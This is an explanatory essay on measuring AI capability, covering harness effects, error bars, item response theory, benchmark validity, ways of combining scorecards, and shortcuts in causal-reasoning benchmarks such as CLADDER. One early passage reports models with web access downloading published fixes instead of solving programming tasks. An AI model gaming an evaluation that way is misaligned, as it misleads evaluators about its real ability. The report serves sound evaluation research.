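People usually use a language model through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that make it a working system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because companies often don't disclose its parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and users interact with the whole system anyway. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

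In their example of a history test taken with internet access, giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but a tester who wants to measure memory has to take it away from both the people and the system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search makes up for unreliable recall of public facts and also hides the lack of a memory for private experience. For example, a search engine can't find what a user told the system last Tuesday.

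Something similar happened in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of programming tasks from real software projects whose fixes were already online. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed the models' network access.

The harness can make a large difference to scores even without such a leak. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer. But scores also vary between runs of an identical setup, so a comparison like this needs a control.

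Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses and, as a baseline, ran the same model in the same harness again. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, the same as a plain rerun. No harness was consistently best, but some combinations of model and harness showed large differences. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue after hitting the limit on response length. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those harnesses on the hardest tasks.

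Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for rankings. They calculated reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across benchmarks it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding tasks helps only up to a ceiling:

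$$R_{\max} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MH}/h}$$

Here V_M is the variance due to the models, V_MH is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal and the tester uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are. With eight harnesses, the limit is 0.89. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. A tester can therefore evaluate a product with the harness it comes with, but needs results from several harnesses to make a claim about the model inside it.

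### How far chance can move a score

A test contains only some of the questions that the tester could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which estimates the size of this variation. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

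If a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 72% to 88%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

The questions also have to be independent. If ten of them concern the same passage, a system that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages, three times what the simple formula gave.

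Miller recommends comparing two systems by giving both the same questions and looking at the difference on each one. Suppose one system gets 80 out of 100 right and the other gets 76. If the two scores are treated as independent, the four-point gap has a standard error of almost 6 points. But if the systems differ on only eight questions, with the first right on six and the second right on two, using the per-question differences reduces the standard error to 2.8 points. The gap is still small enough to be due to chance.

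The simple formula works poorly for small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual interval depends. They simulated thousands of tests with known accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the system never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 84% to 100% in that case.

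Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. The tester can ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times halves it. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Variation between runs can be large on long tasks. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

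The human sample also adds error, and the same formula applies. For a system at the 75th percentile, the standard error is about 9 percentile points with a sample of 24 people and 1.4 with 1,000. Without these figures, readers of a scorecard may mistake chance variation for progress. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

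### Item response theory

A percentage treats all questions alike, although success on some is better evidence of ability than success on others. Item response theory takes account of this. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses its two-parameter formula for the chance that system i gets item j right:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

This is the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capability θ, but each item now has its own difficulty b and its own steepness a, called its discrimination. In this made-up example, two systems answer three items:

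| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | right | right |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | wrong | right |

Both systems score two out of three. But as ability rises from 0 to 1, the chance of success rises from 50% to 88% on item 2 and only from 38% to 50% on item 3. Weaker systems get item 3 right almost as often as stronger ones, so success on it is poor evidence of ability. The best-fitting values of θ are about 1.2 for X and −0.3 for Y, although Y solved the hardest item. Three answers are far too few for a real estimate, and in practice researchers estimate the difficulties and discriminations from many systems' answers to many items.

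Items in real benchmarks differ by this much or more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. Accounting for these differences can still have only a modest effect on rankings. When *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) applied the formula to part of Humanity's Last Exam, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.857 with the ranking by plain accuracy.

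Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as a better way to combine the tasks within a faculty than simply aggregating the scores. But it could mislead a tester who puts people and AI systems on one scale without checking that they find the same items hard. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that people and models often find different items hard. Each of the 20 models correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even in the easiest condition, and some models missed hundreds of other questions.

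### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

A precise score is of little use if the test items measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues' review of construct validity is the broadest check on how often benchmark authors deal with this problem. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Experts then reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

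| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Picked at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

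The 16% is strikingly low because a standard error takes one line of arithmetic. The other low figures are easier to excuse, since realistic tasks and random samples take more work, but without them a score supports fewer conclusions. In 12.3% of the articles, all the items came from data that was easy to get. In 61.2%, the benchmark measured something with several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend a separate score for each part.

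They also examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as an example. They judged it generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning. Its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a weakness in any of the three.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Practice may have improved since then, but Kang and colleagues' audit of image benchmarks suggests that the gaps in human baselines were still common at the start of 2026.

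### Four checks on a row

Anyone with access to a test's items can check whether it measures the ability it is named for. One way is an ablation test, which removes information needed to solve an item to see whether accuracy falls to chance. Suppose a short story says that Lena has moved to Oslo, and a question asks which of four cities she lives in now. Without the sentence about the move, a system should be right about 25% of the time over many such items. If it still gets 60%, it must be finding the answers another way. The correct city might be the only one mentioned elsewhere in the story, or the system might have seen the items in training.

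A perturbation test changes an item slightly to see whether the answer changes only when it should. Suppose an item asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at three and takes two hours. Changing the train to a bus should leave the answer at five, and changing the journey to three hours should make it six. The tester needs both kinds of change because a system that always repeats a memorised answer would pass the first and fail the second, while one that is easily confused by wording might do the opposite. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, and take this as a likely sign of contamination.

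A model can still use shortcuts on private items. Shortcuts are surface regularities that give the right answer without the ability being tested. A tester can look for them with a simple-model baseline, the score of a basic classifier trained on surface features of the items. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether one event caused another, half with the answer yes. The word "because" appears in 400 of the "yes" items and 100 of the "no" items. A program that answers yes whenever the word appears, and no otherwise, will get 800 right without any causal reasoning. A language model's score of 82% on this test would then be weak evidence of causal reasoning. The model might still have the ability, but the tester would need items without the word to find out.

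The transfer test is the hardest of the four to pass by accident. It checks whether success on one test predicts success on an independent test of the same ability. If one planning test uses travel itineraries and another uses delivery routes, the systems that do best on the first should also tend to do best on the second. Scores on the first should also predict scores on the second better than they predict scores on a vocabulary test. Otherwise, the two planning tests may only show that some systems are better at everything.

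In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the models ranked on the rest. Tests of the same ability usually ranked the models similarly, but reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a strong general factor could produce this pattern even if knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. Even so, a high correlation between two reasoning tests is not enough to show that either measures reasoning in particular.

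In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two tests' results better than a shared subject did. Two multiple-choice tests of the same ability may therefore agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice, so a convincing transfer test should use different formats.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, appeared to be in the wrong category. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

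## Combining the rows into a single score

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points from their ten domains and call the total the AGI score. A system that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI. In October 2025 they gave 27 points to GPT-4 and 57 to GPT-5.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
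| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, because GPT-4 could not process images or sound at all and GPT-5 can partly do both. The two models scored the same on storing new memories, retrieving old ones, and speed.

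In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models.

### Equal weights

Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, so the total equals the average of the ten domain percentages. A system can therefore make up for points lost in one domain with points from any other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with full marks in nine domains and none for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They advise publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, a comparison that fits poorly with a total in which strong domains make up for weak ones.

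The total also depends on how the abilities are divided into domains. Merging the three memory domains into one and dropping speed, which would roughly follow Burnell and colleagues' list, would leave seven equally weighted domains. With the same test answers, GPT-5's total would then rise from 57% to 70%, while GPT-4's would rise only from 27% to 29%.

The weights within a domain also affect the score. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing, 4 of them for transcribing speech. It scored zero for telling speech sounds apart, for rhythm and for musical judgement. If the domain's five parts had equal weights, GPT-5's auditory score would drop from 60% to 33%.

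### Averages that penalise a weak row

Other kinds of average give low scores more influence. The generalised mean of n scores x₁ to xₙ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. With p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores multiplied together. Here is what happens to two imaginary systems with only two scores each:

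| Exponent p | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Toward −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

GPT-5's ten domain scores have an arithmetic mean of 57%. Their generalized mean with exponent p = 0.5 is 49%. At p = 0, which gives the geometric mean, and at every negative exponent, the result is zero because one of the ten scores is zero.

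The geometric mean seems too harsh, because a zero for any one ability makes the whole score zero. A deaf person would get no points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that deaf people have no general intelligence. The geometric mean also can't distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, since both have a zero for memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because the domains depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs memories that last. Since no single exponent is obviously right, he averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

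$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

A perfectly even system gets the same score as under the arithmetic mean, and an uneven one gets less. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' figure, but this makes little difference.)

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any score below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. As a result, he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. That figure is an artefact of the floor he chose. A floor a thousand times lower would halve it to 8%, because the tenth root of a thousandth is about a half, and GPT-5's results give no basis for choosing one floor over another. The coherence measure depends less on the floor, and comes to about 22% for GPT-5 with a true zero and no floor.

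A bigger problem is that the measure depends heavily on whether the weakest score is exactly zero. Suppose an update let GPT-5 recall a short list from an earlier session, and this earned it one of the ten points for memory storage. Its arithmetic total would rise only from 57 to 58, but its coherence score would double to about 48%. Fourati regards large gains from modest improvements in the weakest areas as a merit of the measure, which is partly right, because a little memory is far more useful than none. But Hendrycks and colleagues award points in coarse steps, so a large part of the score can depend on whether a grader thinks a system barely passed one subtest.

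Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, of which versions of the model solved about 10% to 18%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. I would not put much weight on this when choosing a measure, because a percentage of puzzles and a percentage of a scorecard have no common unit.

The match does not recur in his second example either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a coherence score of 67% across 17 benchmarks, but it solved 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

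Counting passes is a simpler way to keep one strength from hiding several weaknesses. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). An excellent result on one task can't make up for a failure on another, though a system can fail two and still meet the standard. With a pass mark of 90% in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, GPT-5 would pass three and GPT-4 none. The drawback is that the count doesn't reflect any progress below the pass mark.

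### What a missing row does to the total

None of these formulas can penalise a weakness that has no row. As an illustration, suppose someone added four rows to GPT-5's table, for causal reasoning, theory of mind, physical action and goal setting, and gave all 14 rows equal weight. If GPT-5 scored y percent on average in the new rows, its total would be

$$T = \frac{10 \times 57 + 4y}{14}$$

| Average score in the four new rows | New total |
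|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 57% | 57% |
| 100% | 69% |

The total could range from 41% to 69% without any change in the ten original scores. That range is nearly as large as the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Its two ends are not estimates of how GPT-5 would do. Leaving out the four rows gives the same total as assuming that GPT-5 would score 57% on them.

Giving an ability few points has a similar effect to leaving it out. In the original scorecard, theory of mind is worth two points, and GPT-5 gets both. If it had failed completely, its total would have been 55 instead of 57, and few readers would have drawn a different conclusion. If theory of mind were one of 14 equally weighted rows, the same failure would lower the total by about seven points.

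### The argument that omissions matter little

Assuming an average score for a missing row is reasonable if a system's abilities rise and fall together, and there is good evidence that they do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that language models' capabilities are interrelated, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite them for the finding that many capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in a model's main phase of training. Desai and colleagues' comparison also found close agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests, which fits a strong general factor.

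The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The scale compares models with one another, so these scores are not percentages of human performance. The index covers many more models than the AGI score and includes margins of error. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166 and overlaps heavily with that of its closest rival.

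An index like this can show changes that are hard to see in separate tests. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that answer directly. It rose by 14 points a year once developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If most abilities follow the same trend, a forecaster may not need a separate row for each one.

But part of the correlation comes from comparing very different models. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Computing power could have a similar effect here. The index includes both small models from 2023 that score below 70 and the leading models of 2026, and almost any two abilities that improve with scale would correlate across such a range. Among the top few models, the correlation could be much weaker.

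A correlation also doesn't measure the level of an ability. If five systems score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the existing tests and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a new one, the correlation is perfect even though all five have failed the new test. When every system scores zero, as both did for memory storage, the correlation can't be calculated.

Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, score 159 and 156 on Epoch AI's index, well above GPT-5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that they scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the games. The index ranked the two models in the right order, but readers could not have told from it that both would score close to zero.

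The harness may explain some of this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.6 did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Still, a score of 0.43% would only rise to about 1.3% if it tripled.

The gap then closed quickly. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The general factor had therefore been a better guide to the models' future performance on such games than to their performance in April, when they had high index scores but could not yet play the games.

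A single score is a weaker guide to abilities that are less like the ones its tests measure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in another widely used index. Three cover knowledge work, two coding and two science, and the remaining two, labelled general, include a version of Humanity's Last Exam. A system can do all of this work at a computer. If its results on the nine agree, there is some reason to expect it to do well on a tenth task of the same kind, but very little to expect it to fold laundry or pick a worthwhile research question. To find out, someone has to test those abilities in a range of models and see whether the results follow the same trend.

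### Reporting a profile or a single number

A profile reports each row separately, which makes it more useful than a single score to someone choosing a system for a job. GPT-5's total of 57 could also belong to a system with 5.7 points in every domain. That system would be worse at mathematics but could remember a customer from one week to the next, so a company that needs an assistant for long projects might well prefer it.

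A profile is sometimes enough to rank two systems. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks higher under any weights that count a domain where it improved. When each system is better in some domains, the ranking depends on the weights. A profile leaves the choice of weights to the reader, who may know what the system will be used for.

Profiles also have problems. Each row's score is based on fewer questions than the total, so chance affects it more. A company can advertise its best rows and leave out the rest. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress is speeding up would have to interpret ten trends instead of one, so a single index is better for that purpose, as long as its tests stay comparable over time.

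Neither format requires evaluators to say what went untested. This became a practical issue in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society notes that he named no definition or test. It responded by comparing Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and stated that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of their dimensions.

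A scorecard could do the same in little space by listing the total, the lowest row and the untested abilities together. For GPT-5, it would list a total of 57 out of 100, a zero for long-term memory storage, and no result for motor control or setting its own goals.

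## Measuring causal reasoning

Causal reasoning includes predicting what an action will do and working out what would have happened without it. The scorecards barely cover it separately, if at all, but it has an exact mathematical theory, so test writers can invent a question and calculate the right answer. Much of the theory comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

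### Three levels of causal question

Imagine a hospital that records which patients took a drug, how severe their illness was beforehand, and who recovered.

| Severity | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 30% |

Half of all patients have a mild illness. Doctors give the drug mostly to the sickest, so mild cases make up 20% of the treated patients and 80% of the untreated.

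Association concerns what goes with what in the data. The recovery rate in each group is

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{untreated}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$$

Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that the drug does harm.

Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(t) for setting the treatment to t, as opposed to observing that a patient happened to get it. His theory represents causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the hospital, severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment also affects recovery. Giving everyone the drug would remove the arrow from severity to treatment, because severity would no longer influence who gets it. The adjustment formula calculates the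 result:

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid t, z)\,P(z)$$

Here y is recovery and z is severity. The formula weights the recovery rate at each level of severity by that level's share of all patients, not its share of the treated or untreated group. With half the patients mild, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if everyone took the drug and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 if nobody did. The drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points, even though treated patients recover less often than untreated ones.

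A counterfactual question starts from what happened and is about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is whether a severely ill patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

### Why one level does not settle the next

The adjustment formula depends on the graph, and the hospital's table doesn't include one. Suppose staff had recorded severity a week after treatment, and the drug itself had made many mild cases severe. The numbers in the table could be the same. But the extra severe cases would be part of the drug's effect, so if nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery, the drug would actually lower the recovery rate from 70% to 58%. To choose between these two readings, someone has to know how the data arose or run an experiment.

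An experiment still wouldn't answer the question about the patient who recovered. Here are two ways the population of severe patients could be made up:

| What happens to the patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 30% | 0% |
| Recovers only with it | 20% | 50% |
| Recovers only without it | 0% | 30% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50% | 20% |

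In both populations, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it, so even a perfect trial could not tell them apart. Yet among severe patients who took the drug and recovered, 60% would have recovered without it in population A and none in population B. Without knowing more about how the drug works, we can only say that this share is between 0 and 60%.

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) cites the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022. Under the theorem, data from one level alone are not enough to answer questions at a higher level, although assumptions such as a causal graph can sometimes fill the gap. *RAudit* uses the term "rung collapse" for the error a model makes when it answers a higher-level question with evidence that is only good enough for a lower one. Concluding from 58% and 70% that the drug does harm would be an example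 of rung collapse.

If nobody had recorded severity, the remaining data would not determine the drug's effect, even with the graph. Statisticians call such an effect non-identifiable, and a good analyst would decline to estimate it. Declining earns no credit on a test that accepts only yes or no.

### Recalling causes and reasoning about them

A language model can answer that smoking causes cancer because it has read many texts that say so. This causal knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help with a mechanism that nobody has written about. Testing causal reasoning requires questions that a model can't answer from recall.

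*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% when asked whether one thing causes another in stories that agreed with their stored knowledge. A model using only memorized facts, and not the story, would have scored about as well. Test writers have therefore tried stories that contradict common knowledge, nonsense words in place of familiar ones, and invented mechanisms.

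### How CLADDER generates its questions

CLADDER, a program that generates questions, was released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023 and became one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes CLADDER's four components: a causal graph whose variables each have two values, a query about the graph, an engine that calculates the answer, and templates that turn everything into English.

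To produce a question, the program picks one of ten query types, which span Pearl's three levels. It chooses a graph and a matching story, fills in probabilities, and computes whether the answer is yes or no. The finished question describes the causal links, gives some probabilities and ends with the query. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reprints an example in which an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The system must say whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing, and the correct answer is yes.

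The program can write new questions on demand, so a model can't simply have memorised the answers. Jin and colleagues also replaced the nouns with nonsense words and saw essentially no change in performance. They were cautious about what models' scores meant, but some later papers drew much stronger conclusions from CLADDER results.

### Shortcuts in CLADDER

A model that has never seen a particular question may still have learned patterns common to questions generated by the same program. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 9,866 newly generated questions.

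The questions about average treatment effects, such as whether a drug helps, have an easy shortcut. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question lists as many as seven probabilities.

The shortcut fails on the hospital example. A system that compared the recovery rates of 70% without the drug and 58% with it would answer that the drug doesn't help. If the question began with the rates for mild cases, 80% without the drug and 90% with it, the same comparison would happen to give the right answer. But it would fail again if the drug lowered recovery from 80% to 75% in mild cases and raised it from 30% to 50% in severe ones, because the drug would still help on average. Since the shortcut works so well on CLADDER, the benchmark must contain few questions of this kind.

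Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the question's length, a few of the probabilities, and whether phrases like "more likely" appeared. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held out from its training. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, which answered either directly or after reasoning.

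| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

Collider bias arises when two unrelated causes seem related because someone looks only at cases with a shared effect. In CLADDER, the answer to a question about collider bias depends only on its wording. The answer is always no if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and yes if it is whether one does not affect the other. The program prints a correlation but does not use it to work out the answer, so the forest's perfect score required no causal reasoning.

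Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models further on CLADDER questions with answers. The models had probably seen little or no CLADDER data before, and they initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000. All four improved at about the same rate, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. This is more consistent with learning surface patterns than with learning a difficult skill.

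Companies may have unintentionally trained their models on CLADDER. Many public websites host copies of its questions, and researchers have used its data in more than 20 other evaluations. Clarke and colleagues think this exposure is the most likely explanation for recent models' high scores, although they can't inspect the training data.

#### Removing information

In ablation tests, removing the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first probability, the second, or all the information needed for the calculation should have lowered accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher.

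The small drop in score when the graph is removed is weaker evidence than it appears. A sensible person who read only the coffee figures would probably assume a simple causal link and answer yes, and on most CLADDER questions that would be correct. The result does show that a model can score high without using the graph, which is a serious fault in a test of causal reasoning.

Models scored 61% to 71% even without the numbers, which is harder to excuse because nobody can calculate an answer from missing figures. They must have used something else, perhaps the wording or general knowledge about the topic. But the best models score above 90% on complete questions, so they clearly do use the figures. Clarke and colleagues' results don't show how often they do more than compare two of them.

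Tiny changes in wording could also have large effects. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about zero. It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question about different variables. These runs appear to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, it answered 99.1% of questions of this type correctly, so such failures must be much rarer.

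#### What the shortcuts explain

A total score on CLADDER is poor evidence of causal reasoning, because a random forest classifier that does no causal reasoning gets 87%. The commercial models may still reason causally. The random forest learned from thousands of labelled answers, but the commercial models had no examples in the prompt, so they could have learned patterns peculiar to CLADDER only during training.

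If they had, they should have found the collider bias questions easy. But with reasoning, GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% of them right, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7%. Results on deterministic counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened under fixed rules with no element of chance, support the same conclusion. The forest did no better than guessing on them, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.0% and 93.4% with reasoning.

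GPT-5.5's score on these questions also rose by 24 points when it could reason first. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found a similar effect in models trained on causal problems. Those that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning did significantly better on 1,422 of CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals than those trained to answer directly. Scores on these questions are better evidence of reasoning than CLADDER's overall score, but they aren't proof, because a language model could have learned subtler patterns than the forest did.

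### A suspicious result on CounterBench

To test transfer, Clarke and colleagues gave the models 1,200 questions from CounterBench, an independent benchmark of counterfactual reasoning that uses abstract variable names. Seven commercial models, two of them tested both with and without reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not generalise.

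But the random forest, which uses surface features, scored 79.1% on the same benchmark, so CounterBench has shortcuts of its own. The open models that had trained on 4,000 CLADDER questions also did better than the commercial ones, scoring from 59% to 72%. This is evidence against the theory that the commercial models had learned CLADDER's patterns from exposure, because that should have helped them in the same way. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the features that the forest uses.

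It is also strange that every commercial model scored so close to 50%. The models span several generations, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and all their scores are within the margin of error of guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% of CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals right but only 50.3% of CounterBench. If weak reasoning were the cause, stronger models would normally score at least somewhat higher than weaker ones. A tester should check three things before blaming the models.

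The answer key is probably not completely scrambled, because the forest could not have predicted a scrambled key. But a partly wrong key could still produce this result. For example, if half the questions contained a negation and the key had the wrong answer to all of those, a perfect reasoner would score 50%. Someone could check the key by solving the questions with a short program and reading a few dozen by hand.

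Suppose a question says that A causes B and asks whether B would have happened without A. The answer is no if A is B's only possible cause, but B might have others. A cautious model that always chose the same answer in such cases would score 50% on a balanced test. Counting how often each model answered yes would reveal this, but Clarke and colleagues' table gives only accuracy.

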